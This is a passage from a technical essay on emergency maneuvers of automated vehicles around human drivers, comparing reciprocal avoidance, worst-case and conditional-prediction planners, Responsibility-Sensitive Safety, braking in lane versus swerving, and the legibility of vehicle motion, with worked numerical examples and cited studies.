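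This works well if B really doesn't react. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, by van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, shows what happens when B uses the same method. For example, if two automated cars, each 2 metres wide, are 2 seconds from a head-on collision on an east–west road, they must move apart sideways at 1 metre per second to pass. Each assumes the other will go straight, so one moves north and the other south, each at 1 metre per second. They are now separating twice as fast as necessary. In the next cycle, each calculates that it can go straight again, because the other's current movement is enough to avoid a crash. Both straighten up, which puts them back on a collision course, so both swerve again.

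In theory these two cars still narrowly miss each other, because they separate at double speed for half the time. Real cars have less margin because, at the limit of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, a car needs about a sixth of a second to reach its sideways speed and as long again to lose it.

In this example the cars agree on which side to pass but keep swerving and straightening. Van den Berg and colleagues distinguish this from a "reciprocal dance", in which the two parties keep choosing the same side, like the walkers on the pavement. The fixed-path assumption can also cause a reciprocal dance. If the human moves north, the vehicle predicts that they will keep going north and turns south. By then the human may also be turning south, in response to where the vehicle was a second ago, so the vehicle's prediction flips again. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the same pattern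 between robots and pedestrians. The robot fails to predict what the person will do and moves in a way that surprises them, which makes their reaction even harder to predict.

### The human as a partner who does half

In van den Berg and colleagues' solution, each robot makes only half the correction. It takes the average of its current velocity, *v*<sub>A</sub>, and one that would avoid the collision even if the other robot kept its velocity. A new velocity *v*′ is forbidden if 2*v*′ − *v*<sub>A</sub> lies in the velocity obstacle. They call the set of forbidden velocities a *reciprocal velocity obstacle*.

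In the example, each car now moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, so they separate at the required 1 metre per second. Going straight stays forbidden in the next cycle, so neither car straightens up too early. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that this method prevents both collisions and oscillation if the two robots pass on the same side. They also prove that the robots agree on a side if each makes the smallest possible change to its current velocity. In a perfectly symmetrical head-on approach, however, the smallest changes to the left and right are equal, so the rule doesn't determine which side each robot chooses.

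People have not agreed to make half of the evasive movement. The table shows how far apart the centres of the two cars would be when they meet if neither changed its maneuver. The centres must be at least 2 metres apart for the cars to pass.

| What the vehicle does | Human goes straight | Human moves away at 0.5 m/s | Human moves to the same side at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the whole correction (1 m/s) | 2 m | 3 m | 1 m |
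| Makes half the correction (0.5 m/s) | 1 m | 2 m | 0 m |

Frequent updates help if the human goes straight. Each time the vehicle recalculates, it covers half of the sideways distance still needed, so after ten updates it would be only a few millimetres short. But that assumes it can change its sideways speed instantly. A car that steers at 6 metres per second squared from 0.9 seconds before impact moves 2.4 metres sideways, which is enough. If it steers half as hard for the first 0.3 seconds, while it finds out whether the human is helping, it moves less than 1.8 metres and the cars clip each other.

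Under the general formula, one party can make any fraction of the correction and the other makes the rest. If the vehicle makes the whole correction, the formula reduces to the ordinary velocity obstacle, and the oscillation can return if the human also reacts fully. The vehicle needs to know how much of the correction this particular person will make, and the formula can't supply that.

Even when all robots follow the rule, two of them can choose conflicting sides to pass on and keep swerving back and forth. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles* that each robot has to head for its goal. It therefore chooses the velocity closest to the one that would take it there, which may not be the smallest change from its current velocity. They changed the rule so that a robot does half the work of avoiding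 the collision if it passes on the expected side, and all of it otherwise. This greatly reduced the oscillation among small robots with a top speed of half a metre per second. An automated vehicle could likewise take full responsibility for avoiding the collision whenever it goes to the less expected side, but the human and the vehicle would still need the same definition of the expected side.

### The human as an adversary

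A more cautious planner guards against everything people could physically do, without guessing what they will do. It accepts a maneuver only if the vehicle never enters the other party's reachable set, which grows quickly. A car that can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared could be 12 metres to either side after two seconds if nothing blocked it. That range is wider than most roads, so the planner would reject every swerve. It would also reject stopping, because the other car could steer into a stopped vehicle.

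Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing to guarantee that no other vehicle will hit it. They add that a vehicle required to avoid such situations could never drive on public roads.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem* in crowds. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. For a car, freezing can mean stopping in the path of an oncoming driver who could have got past if the car had moved over.

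Worst-case assumptions can make a robot freeze, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it predicts exactly where everyone intends to walk. If people are coming toward it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would step aside a little, as they do for each other, but the planner cannot represent that. In one run, the robot collided with a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

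His alternative predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's own. It first estimates how likely each path is on its own, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that falls toward zero when two of them come too close. For two paths a distance *d* apart, the factor is 1 − *s* × exp(−*d*/2*h*²), where *s* sets how strong the effect is and *h* how far it extends. The most likely combinations are those in which everyone gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely combination, then recalculates.

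In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor among 5 to 30 people, and it completed 488 runs using several planners. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the cooperative planner, which did. The cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control.

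That is good evidence that people make room for a slow robot, though an operator always walked within a few metres of it and may have affected how the crowd behaved. The robot also had time to stop if people didn't make room. But a car may not be able to turn back once it heads for a gap that an oncoming driver is expected to open.

### The human as someone who responds

*Conditional prediction* asks what the human will do if the vehicle takes a particular action, and repeats the question for each action the vehicle is considering. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied it to driving. They first used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function *R*<sub>H</sub>, a formula for how much a human driver likes each outcome. Their car then predicts that the driver will choose whatever scores highest,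 given what the car does:

*u*<sub>H</sub>\*(*u*<sub>R</sub>) = the human action *u*<sub>H</sub> that maximises *R*<sub>H</sub>(*u*<sub>R</sub>, *u*<sub>H</sub>).

The car predicts the human's response to each of its possible actions *u*<sub>R</sub> and picks the action with the best result for itself. In a version that allows for human error, Sadigh and colleagues make the probability of each response proportional to exp(*R*<sub>H</sub>). If there are two possible responses and one scores a point more than the other, the driver is expected to choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time.

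A car that treats the human as a moving obstacle waits and merges behind. A car that uses conditional prediction merges in front because it predicts that the human will brake in response. In other situations, such a car has blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, or has backed up slightly at a junction so that the driver would go first. These maneuvers emerged from the car's calculations, and nobody programmed them as signals.

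If the human doesn't respond as predicted, the car has put itself in danger. The formula assumes that drivers always pick the best response, but the merging experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this. The formula also assumes that the human responds to the car's whole planned action, which a real driver can't see in advance.

Reaction time makes this worse in an emergency. In the head-on example at the start, the automated vehicle moved too late to influence the human's first swerve. A conditional prediction that assumes the human responds at once would therefore be wrong when the vehicle most needs it to be right. A better version would predict the human's first move from the scene alone and let the vehicle's actions affect only the human's later moves.

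*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) addresses differences between drivers. The car in the study learns about a driver by provoking a reaction, for example by edging forward at a junction to see whether the other car gives way. This worked better than just watching, but a vehicle doesn't have time for it in the last second before a crash.

#### A test with human drivers

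Developers usually test such planners against simulated people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that this can be misleading because a simulator that matches reality for one version of the software may not match it for the next. The new version may very occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the test won't reveal this unless someone has built that confusion into the simulator.

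In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had 20 people, in pairs, merge onto a one-lane road in a virtual-reality driving simulator. In half the trials, without being told, they met a car controlled by an adapted version of the 2016 planner instead of each other. Drivers collided in about 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% with another person, but there were only 14 collisions in all and the difference was not statistically significant.

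The other results were clearer. Drivers spent significantly longer looking at the automated car and reported feeling safe less often. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as aggressive or hard to read. One wrote that the green car didn't seem to know whether to accelerate or stop. Scarì and colleagues had to change the planner's model of the car and retune its goals to fit the simulator, so some of these effects may come from their version rather than from conditional prediction in general.

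Drivers also reacted to the odd behaviour in opposite ways. Five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, while seven became more cautious. A planner designed around a single typical response would be wrong about one of the two groups.

### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving technology, proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) as a compromise between trusting other drivers and guarding against everything they could do. The vehicle assumes a reasonable worst case. For example, it assumes that a car ahead may brake suddenly, but no harder than a set limit. If that limit were infinite, the vehicle would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were stationary.

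*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that an RSS rule has two parts: a condition the vehicle can check instantly, such as a safe distance, and a *proper response*. The proper response is a way of driving that is guaranteed to avoid a collision if the vehicle starts it while the condition still holds. For cars on a single road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions will occur if everyone responds properly.

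For two cars meeting head-on, the safe distance is the sum of what each needs to stop. Each is assumed to speed up at a rate *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brake at a rate *b*. A car travelling at speed *v* therefore reaches *v*<sub>ρ</sub> = *v* + *ρa*, and needs

½(*v* + *v*<sub>ρ</sub>)*ρ* + *v*<sub>ρ</sub>²/2*b*.

Suppose two cars approach head-on at 40 mph each, with a response time of half a second and *a* at 2 metres per second squared. The car on the wrong side brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the other at 4, since RSS requires harder braking from the driver in the wrong. The safe distance is then about 94 metres, or 2.6 seconds before impact. These values are illustrative, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the real ones.

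A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both along the road and across it. The proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If two cars are already in the same lane and get too close along the road, both must brake. If they are about to pass and one drifts toward the other, that car must stop drifting, and the other must not move toward it. The basic response doesn't involve a swerve in either case, so there is no need to guess which way the other car will swerve.

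An automated vehicle may need to swerve when another driver doesn't respond properly. The last of the five common-sense rules behind Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. In the paper's example, an object suddenly appears in front of the vehicle. The vehicle must veer into the next lane, even if that breaks a traffic rule, as long as it wouldn't cause another collision.

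To decide whether a swerve would work, RSS uses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a "naive prediction". It assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keep slowing until it stops. RSS therefore treats a human driver who has made a mistake as an object on a fixed path, even when the driver may be about to correct the mistake. If a driver who has drifted across the line steers back, the prediction is wrong.

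Under RSS, the vehicle's first movement must still be consistent with the basic proper response to everyone nearby. When the danger comes from the side, that should rule out starting the maneuver by steering toward the other car. The rule makes the vehicle's first move easier to anticipate, but it could also prevent a maneuver that would avoid a crash. In the Leeds experiment, most drivers avoided a car that cut steeply across their lane by steering behind it.

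The guarantee also concerns responsibility more than safety. A vehicle that follows RSS should never cause a crash if the model's assumptions hold, but it can still be in one. If a human makes a mistake and both parties then swerve into each other, the human is at fault under RSS.

### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems at speeds up to 130 km/h. Under the regulation, these systems should perform at least as well as a "careful and competent" human driver, according to Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The regulation provides two computer models of such a driver. The first uses data from trained drivers and simulates emergency braking after a reaction time. The second judges risk with *fuzzy logic*, which allows for degrees of danger between safe and unsafe. Simulations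 of these models show which crashes a good driver could have avoided, as a guide to which ones the automated system should avoid.

Both models avoid crashes only by braking, and Wang and colleagues argue that reference models should also include evasive steering. The regulation applies the two models when another car cuts in, moves out and reveals something ahead, or slows down. In all three situations the traffic is going the same way, and braking is often enough. A system could match both models and still choose badly when an oncoming driver swerves. Waymo's reference driver, the active inference model described earlier, can steer as well as brake, but it too assumes that the other car won't react.

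On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the newer rules on ADSs mentioned at the start, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Once in force, it will apply in every country that is party to the underlying agreement, except those that object or opt out, according to the United Nations notice. Each country has to put a companion text, called a global technical regulation, into effect through its own rulemaking, however, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes.

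GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes separate requirements for normal driving, critical situations and failures. The manufacturer must also present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. If the system's emergency planner relies on people to hold their course or make half of the evasive maneuver, the safety case should include evidence that they will.

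## Should the vehicle take the best maneuver or the one people expect?

In an invented case, an automated vehicle can either brake in its lane or swerve into a gap beside it. If it brakes, it has a 50% chance of a mild crash, with a severity of 2 on an arbitrary scale, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it swerves, it crashes only if the human moves into the same gap, but that crash would have a severity of 10. The vehicle estimates a 5% chance of this, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. On these figures, swerving is the optimal maneuver.

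But the 5% might come from recordings in which the other vehicle stayed in its lane, and people may react differently to one that swerves. Drivers who steer around a moving obstacle tend to steer in the direction it is moving, so the swerve could lead the human driver to steer into the gap. Swerving and braking have equal expected harm when the chance of this is 10%. If the swerve raises the chance to 20%, the expected harm of swerving is 2, and braking is better.

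More generally, suppose braking leads to a crash of severity *B* with probability *c*, and a failed swerve leads to one of severity *S*. Swerving is better only if the chance that the human moves into the gap is below *cB*/*S*. If the braking crash were three times as severe, the break-even point would be 30%, and the vehicle should swerve even if that chance were 20%.

If the vehicle swerves too late to affect the human's first move, as in the earlier head-on example, the same estimate applies to both maneuvers. That estimate may still be too low, because the gap the vehicle rates best may also look best to the human.

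*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* argues that every maneuver in traffic redistributes risk by changing both the probability of a collision and its severity. Debates about unavoidable crashes often treat the collision as certain and discuss only its severity. That leaves out the human's reaction, which in this example determines which maneuver the vehicle should take.

### What braking in lane offers

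The main alternative to calculating the best maneuver each time is one simple response that people can learn to expect, such as braking hard in the lane. The aim is *predictability*, or how closely a movement matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Predictability differs from legibility, which concerns how quickly an observer can work out the goal from the movement.

In the same head-on example, with the cars 54 metres apart and each travelling at 40 mph, the other driver gains time if the automated vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of swerving. The cars then meet after almost 1.9 seconds rather than 1.5, and by then the human can have moved more than 3 metres sideways. The human needs to move only 2 metres, in either direction, for the cars to miss each other.

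| What the human does | Vehicle swerves left without braking | Vehicle brakes in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves right, toward the same side | Crash at a closing speed of about 80 mph | Cars pass |
| Swerves left | Cars pass | Cars pass |
| Brakes after one second and keeps straight | Cars pass narrowly | Crash at about 23 mph |
| Does nothing | Cars pass narrowly | Crash at about 47 mph |

Braking removes the worst outcome and the need to guess a side, but the vehicle gives up a clean escape when the human doesn't swerve. In Hancock and de Ridder's hill scenario, 31 of 32 drivers swerved, which favours braking, but a driver looking at a phone won't swerve. These figures also assume a dry road with room on both sides.

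#### Davnall's argument from tyre grip

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Davnall (2019) defends braking in a straight line on physical grounds. A tyre can supply only a limited force before it starts to slide, and a sliding tyre grips less well. Braking and steering share that limited force, so a car that swerves must brake less hard or risk a skid.

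The braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared in total, using 6 for steering leaves √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3, for braking. After one second, a car that started at 40 mph and only braked has slowed to 22 mph. A car that also steered has moved 3 metres to the side but is still doing 28 mph, so it would hit anything in its path with about 60% more energy.

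Hard braking also uses up the tyres' grip, but it makes steering afterwards easier. At 20 mph, a car needs half as much road to move 3 metres sideways as it does at 40 mph.

Davnall adds that a car that skids or spins may hit something side-on, and cars protect their occupants less well in side impacts. Davnall cites British figures in which a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3% for a frontal impact and 25% for one to the driver's side.

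The argument also covers how people react. In one of Davnall's examples, schoolchildren run into the road and the car swerves toward the pavement to miss them. The children may jump back onto the pavement, into the car's path. They might also jump back if the car braked in a straight line, but then it would not be heading for the pavement.

These arguments apply most strongly to the narrow case Davnall considers, in which a single vehicle will hit something whether it brakes or swerves, and neither object is another vehicle. If a lorry is oncoming, Davnall accepts that mounting a low kerb and then stopping may be safer, and defends braking only as a policy "at least good enough to be worth considering." Braking does give the lorry driver more room to correct the mistake.

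#### Testing a single response

A fixed response is also easier to test. Engineers can measure on a track how quickly a vehicle stops on dry, wet and icy surfaces, and whether it stays in its lane. To test a swerve, they also need to know how the people nearby will react, and simulated people don't reliably react the way real people do. With braking in lane, engineers still have to predict how the driver behind will react, but there are fewer reactions to predict, and nobody has to work out which way the vehicle will go.

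### Crashes that only steering avoids

The most serious objection is that steering can avoid some crashes that braking cannot. Suppose a car needs to move 2.2 metres sideways to clear a stationary obstacle, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate sideways at 6. The table ignores reaction time, which is the same for both maneuvers.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear |
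|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 11 m | 11 m |
| 40 mph | 20 m | 15 m |
| 60 mph | 45 m | 23 m |

At 30 mph, steering gains nothing over braking. At 60 mph, the car can steer around an obstacle 23 to 45 metres ahead but can't stop in time. The car is still moving sideways as it passes, and needs about another 2 metres of road to straighten up, so the next lane must be clear too.

Davnall overstates the risk in arguing that swerving around anything within a car's stopping distance is always wildly risky compared with braking. At 60 mph, a car can steer around an obstacle 40 metres ahead with a sideways acceleration of only 2 metres per second squared, a quarter of the grip assumed here. Davnall's argument is stronger when the obstacle is so close that even the best braking would leave an impact above 50 mph. From 60 mph, that means an obstacle within about 14 metres, which is too close to steer around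 anyway.

The arithmetic doesn't affect another of Davnall's points. Before the car leaves its lane, it has to confirm that the road surface is even, the verge hides no ditch and nobody is about to step out from behind a parked van. Better maps and sensors can supply some of this information, but they can't reveal which way an oncoming driver will turn if the driver hasn't decided yet.

Braking in lane can also fail when the oncoming car would have left room to pass. In Schumann and colleagues' simulations, a driver model that reacted immediately braked so early that it stopped while still partly in the other car's path, and a rule forbidding all steering would have kept it there.

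#### Rules that allow exceptions

A vehicle could brake by default and swerve only in limited cases, rather than whenever it estimates that swerving is better. The most cautious rule would allow a swerve only into space that nobody else can reach in time, such as an empty hard shoulder with a barrier beyond it and no vehicle close enough to enter. That rule would rarely allow a swerve away from an oncoming car, because the oncoming car can usually reach either side.

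A less strict rule would set a required level of confidence. In the opening example, the vehicle might swerve only if it is at least 95% sure that the human's chance of moving into the gap is below the 10% break-even point. An estimate of 5% wouldn't be enough if the true figure could plausibly be 20%.

This standard is demanding, but developers could meet it with data. If the true chance of someone moving into the gap were 10%, the chance that nobody would do so in 29 similar encounters would be less than 5%, so 29 encounters without anyone moving into the gap would just meet the standard. If a failed swerve were so severe that the break-even point fell to 1%, developers would need 299. The vehicle must actually have swerved in every encounter, since the question is how people respond to the swerve. Emergencies are rare enough that even 29 close matches would be hard to find on real roads,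 and people in a simulator would have to react as they do in traffic.

The vehicle could also brake first and steer later if it still needs to, as Malaterre's drivers preferred to do. If a car travelling at 60 mph brakes hard for half a second with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, it slows to about 51 mph with 28 metres left, and can still clear the obstacle by steering at 3 metres per second squared. During that half-second, anyone watching sees a car braking in its lane, and the vehicle has time to see what they do. A closer obstacle leaves less room to steer after the delay, and at 25 metres there would be too little.

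Every exception makes the vehicle somewhat harder to predict. If it brakes in 19 emergencies out of 20 and swerves in the other, drivers who expect it to brake will be right 95% of the time, but the swerve may surprise them more than if they had no expectation. Exceptions are therefore easiest to justify when few people are nearby.

### The driver behind

Davnall treats a collision from behind as the only risk that hard braking directly increases, and gives two reasons to accept it. The impact is usually less violent than in other crashes because the two vehicles start at about the same speed, and the law generally holds the following driver responsible for being too close. Legal responsibility determines who pays, but it doesn't make a passenger's injuries less serious, and Davnall acknowledges that whiplash can be severe.

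Davnall's hardest case is a tarpaulin that blows into the road while a large lorry is tailgating the car. Hitting the tarpaulin is better than stopping suddenly in front of the lorry, but the car would have to identify the tarpaulin with certainty. Davnall is reluctant to let software make that choice, since the same design would go into a whole fleet and misidentifying an object could kill someone.

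Often the vehicle can reduce the risk without making that judgment, by braking only as hard as it needs to. Suppose a car at 40 mph has 32 metres in which to stop, and a driver who takes a second to react is following one second behind. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops with 12 metres to spare but, as calculated earlier, the follower has no gap left. If the car brakes at 5 and the follower still brakes at 8, the car uses the whole 32 metres and the follower never gets closer than about 11. Both cars stay in the lane, so gentler braking is no harder for others to anticipate than hard braking. But it uses up the margin in front, and it can't help when the car needs all its braking force. Crash counts can show how often people run into automated vehicles from behind, but the remedy depends on how much braking each case required.

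### Do people take advantage of cautious vehicles?

If people know that a vehicle will always yield, they may cut in front of it or step into its path, creating emergencies that a vehicle that didn't always yield wouldn't face.

Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, tested this with 17 people in a driving simulator. At each junction, the drivers stopped and chose whether to merge into a gap so small that the car behind it would have to brake. The researchers told them automated cars drove defensively to avoid collisions, but every car in the simulation behaved the same way.

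When the drivers could earn money by finishing within a time limit, they merged in front of automated cars 89.0% of the time and in front of human-driven cars 69.4% of the time. Without the limit, the figures were 27.1% and 34.1%, so any preference was for merging in front of human-driven cars. The difference under time pressure was statistically significant, but the test appears to treat repeated choices by the same 17 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

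Some of the same researchers got a weaker result in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022). They analysed 12 drivers who each turned left across traffic 100 times. As before, the drivers were offered a bonus for speed and told that automated cars were defensive. The gap they accepted half the time was 3.09 seconds in front of automated cars and 3.08 seconds in front of human-driven ones.

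The participants' choices varied less with the automated cars, which Unni and colleagues interpret as greater certainty. That comparison is weak because the simulation offered few gaps between 3 and 6 seconds and only 15% of the cars were automated. Seven of the 12 participants said they preferred to turn in front of automated cars, but the average gap did not reflect this preference.

#### What people have heard beforehand

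What researchers tell participants about automated vehicles may explain some of the disagreement. In *In the driver's mind*, Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024) had 30 people decide whether to overtake a slow car while another approached. A program always controlled the oncoming car, but in half the trials the experimenter pretended to drive it from a second simulator. The team said nothing about how automated vehicles behave and found no overall difference between these trials and the rest in about 3,400 decisions. They cite three earlier studies, one of drivers and two of pedestrians, that also gave no such information and found no difference, and they suggest that the effect may come from what participants are told.

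In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 drivers on a quiet Dutch road, using a car with a fake sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. A professional drove it, holding the bottom of the wheel to hide his hands. The participants were willing to accept significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposed automated car, and favourable information about it led to closer interactions. But they indicated their choice by lowering a hand while parked, and drivers may be bolder when signalling than when actually driving.

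Information alone doesn't explain all the results, since Unni and colleagues gave it to their drivers and found no change in the average gap. The four experiments were all small. They suggest that some people will take advantage of a vehicle they believe is cautious when they have a reason to hurry, but they don't establish how many.

#### What happens on real roads

Recordings of real traffic aren't affected by what researchers tell people, but they have other problems. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) compared Waymo and Lyft test vehicles at junctions where every approach had a stop sign, using about 2,600 encounters, many of them between human drivers.

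Rahmani and colleagues calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to stop before the point where the paths met. When a human went first at a crossing, the average was 0.39 metres per second squared for Waymo vehicles and 0.65 for Lyft vehicles. Human drivers who had been on course to arrive second were also more likely to go ahead of a Lyft vehicle than a Waymo vehicle. They conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's more cautious cars more often, and that Waymo's more human-like driving made this less likely.

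That reading is plausible, but the Lyft figure is close to the 0.61 for pairs of human drivers in the same recordings. If a Lyft vehicle slowed down unprompted, a later driver would also get through first without pushing. And the two companies' vehicles were recording in different cities.

In the same data, human drivers also needed to brake harder when following an automated vehicle through the junction than when following another human. At crossings, the braking they needed averaged 0.69 behind the automated vehicle and 0.53 behind a human for Waymo, and 0.88 and 0.61 for Lyft. Rahmani and colleagues think drivers may have been unsure whether the vehicle was going to yield, and so slowed down late. If so, Lyft's caution did not make its vehicles easy to predict, because the next driver can't tell what a car hesitating at a junction will do.

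Newer field data show a clearer difference. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cases of human drivers cutting in front of Waymo vehicles with 3,172 cases of them cutting in front of other human drivers, all from Waymo's recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo vehicles and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven ones. The difference remained among vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

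Only 9.1% of the gaps in front of Waymo vehicles were under 5 metres, though, against 14.4% for human-driven cars, so this doesn't look like widespread recklessness. Alhuraish and colleagues note that drivers may be exploiting the vehicle's caution or may have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably. Waymo vehicles also keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which may lead people to cut in. Some users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) similarly described overly cautious cars that other drivers cut off.

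#### Making the vehicle less certain to yield

One proposed remedy is to make yielding likely but not certain. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with 27 pedestrians, who each crossed in front of a real vehicle 20 times. Every half-second, if a collision was possible, the vehicle chose at random between full and half speed, using probabilities from a game-theoretic model. In the model, each side becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but is never certain to.

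Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%, so the vehicle did not freeze. But it moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and an operator on board could stop it at any time and had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, who they knew would stop the vehicle, and that they would have been less aggressive if no operator had been on board.

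Randomness of this kind makes a vehicle less predictable, which could be disastrous in the last second, when a pedestrian who has already stepped out needs to know where it is going. But a vehicle can take its turn assertively at a junction and still brake in its lane whenever a collision is imminent. Someone could exploit this braking only by creating a real emergency, which is much riskier than nudging into a gap. The pedestrians who tested the operator faced a vehicle moving much slower than walking pace, and few people would try the same with a car at 40 mph.

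### From ordinary driving to emergencies

Most of the people in these studies had time to decide and could safely decline. A driver at a stop sign can wait for the next gap, and a driver behind a slow car can stay there. Rahmani and colleagues calculated average braking of less than 1 metre per second squared, while an emergency stop takes about 8. Drivers may not show the same preferences when they have one second and no safe option.

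Some effects do carry over, since a driver who cuts in closer leaves the vehicle less room if something then goes wrong. At 50 km/h, though, the 2-metre difference in Alhuraish and colleagues' data is only about 0.14 seconds of travel. An automated vehicle that reacts half a second sooner than a person more than makes up for that, provided it brakes and doesn't need longer to confirm the threat.

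People may also carry over their expectations of automated cars. Someone who merges into a small gap because automated cars are defensive is counting on the car behind to slow down. If it swerves around them instead, it may hit them as they correct their own course. In this respect, the evidence that people exploit automated cars' defensiveness supports braking in lane, since people can exploit only behaviour they can predict.

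Human drivers do not necessarily learn to crowd automated vehicles. In the simulator experiment of *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), they spent 18.1% of their following time at short gaps when more of the trucks were automated, compared with 28.5% when fewer were. According to the paper, its model of how drivers follow has not been checked against emergencies.

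People may not expect an automated vehicle to brake. Only nine of Hancock and de Ridder's 32 drivers touched the brake on the hill, so a driver who expects an automated vehicle to act like a person might expect it to swerve. Researchers could use the same hill to test which maneuver leads to fewer collisions. They could replace one driver in each pair with an automated vehicle that either brakes in its lane or takes the maneuver it calculates to be best, and tell half the participants which to expect.

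## Can people read a vehicle's intent in time?

Few drivers will know what an automated vehicle does in an emergency, so most will have to work it out from how the vehicle moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. A predictable movement is what people expect, while a legible one lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement.

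The motion people expect may not be the one that reveals its goal soonest. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the example of a robot hand reaching for one of two objects. Observers would expect a straight reach, but its first part could lead to either object. If the hand first curves away from the wrong object, its route is less expected, but an observer can tell sooner where it is going. When two cars meet head-on, the goal to infer is the side on which the other car will pass, and a straight approach doesn't reveal it.

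### Measuring legibility

A movement's legibility score is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the movement, with early moments counting for more. If *P*(*t*) is that probability at time *t* and *f*(*t*) is the weight, the score is

∫ *P*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

According to *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022), the weight in the original version is the time remaining. It therefore falls steadily to zero by the end of the movement.

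Suppose an automated vehicle is going to pass an oncoming car on the left. An observer judges the likelihood of this three times, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| How the vehicle moves over | Early (weight 3) | Middle (weight 2) | Late (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays straight, then moves late | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Moves clearly from the start | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

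The first score is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9)/6, and the second is (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.95)/6. By the late moment the observer is almost equally sure in both cases, but an oncoming driver has to act before then.

#### Where the probabilities come from

The observer's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal, given the movement so far, is proportional to the probability of that movement given the goal, multiplied by the probability the observer assigned to the goal beforehand. The vehicle's movement affects the first factor, and its reputation for always doing the same thing affects the second.

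*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the first factor by assuming that a robot heading for a goal is more likely to be at positions near it, following a bell curve. To apply this to a car, suppose its two possible goals are 2 metres to the left and right of its present line, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 metre. When the car has moved *x* metres to the left, the odds on "left" have grown by a factor of exp(4*x*). An observer who initially thought both goals equally likely is 75% sure the car is going left after it has moved 27 centimetres, and 90% sure after 55.

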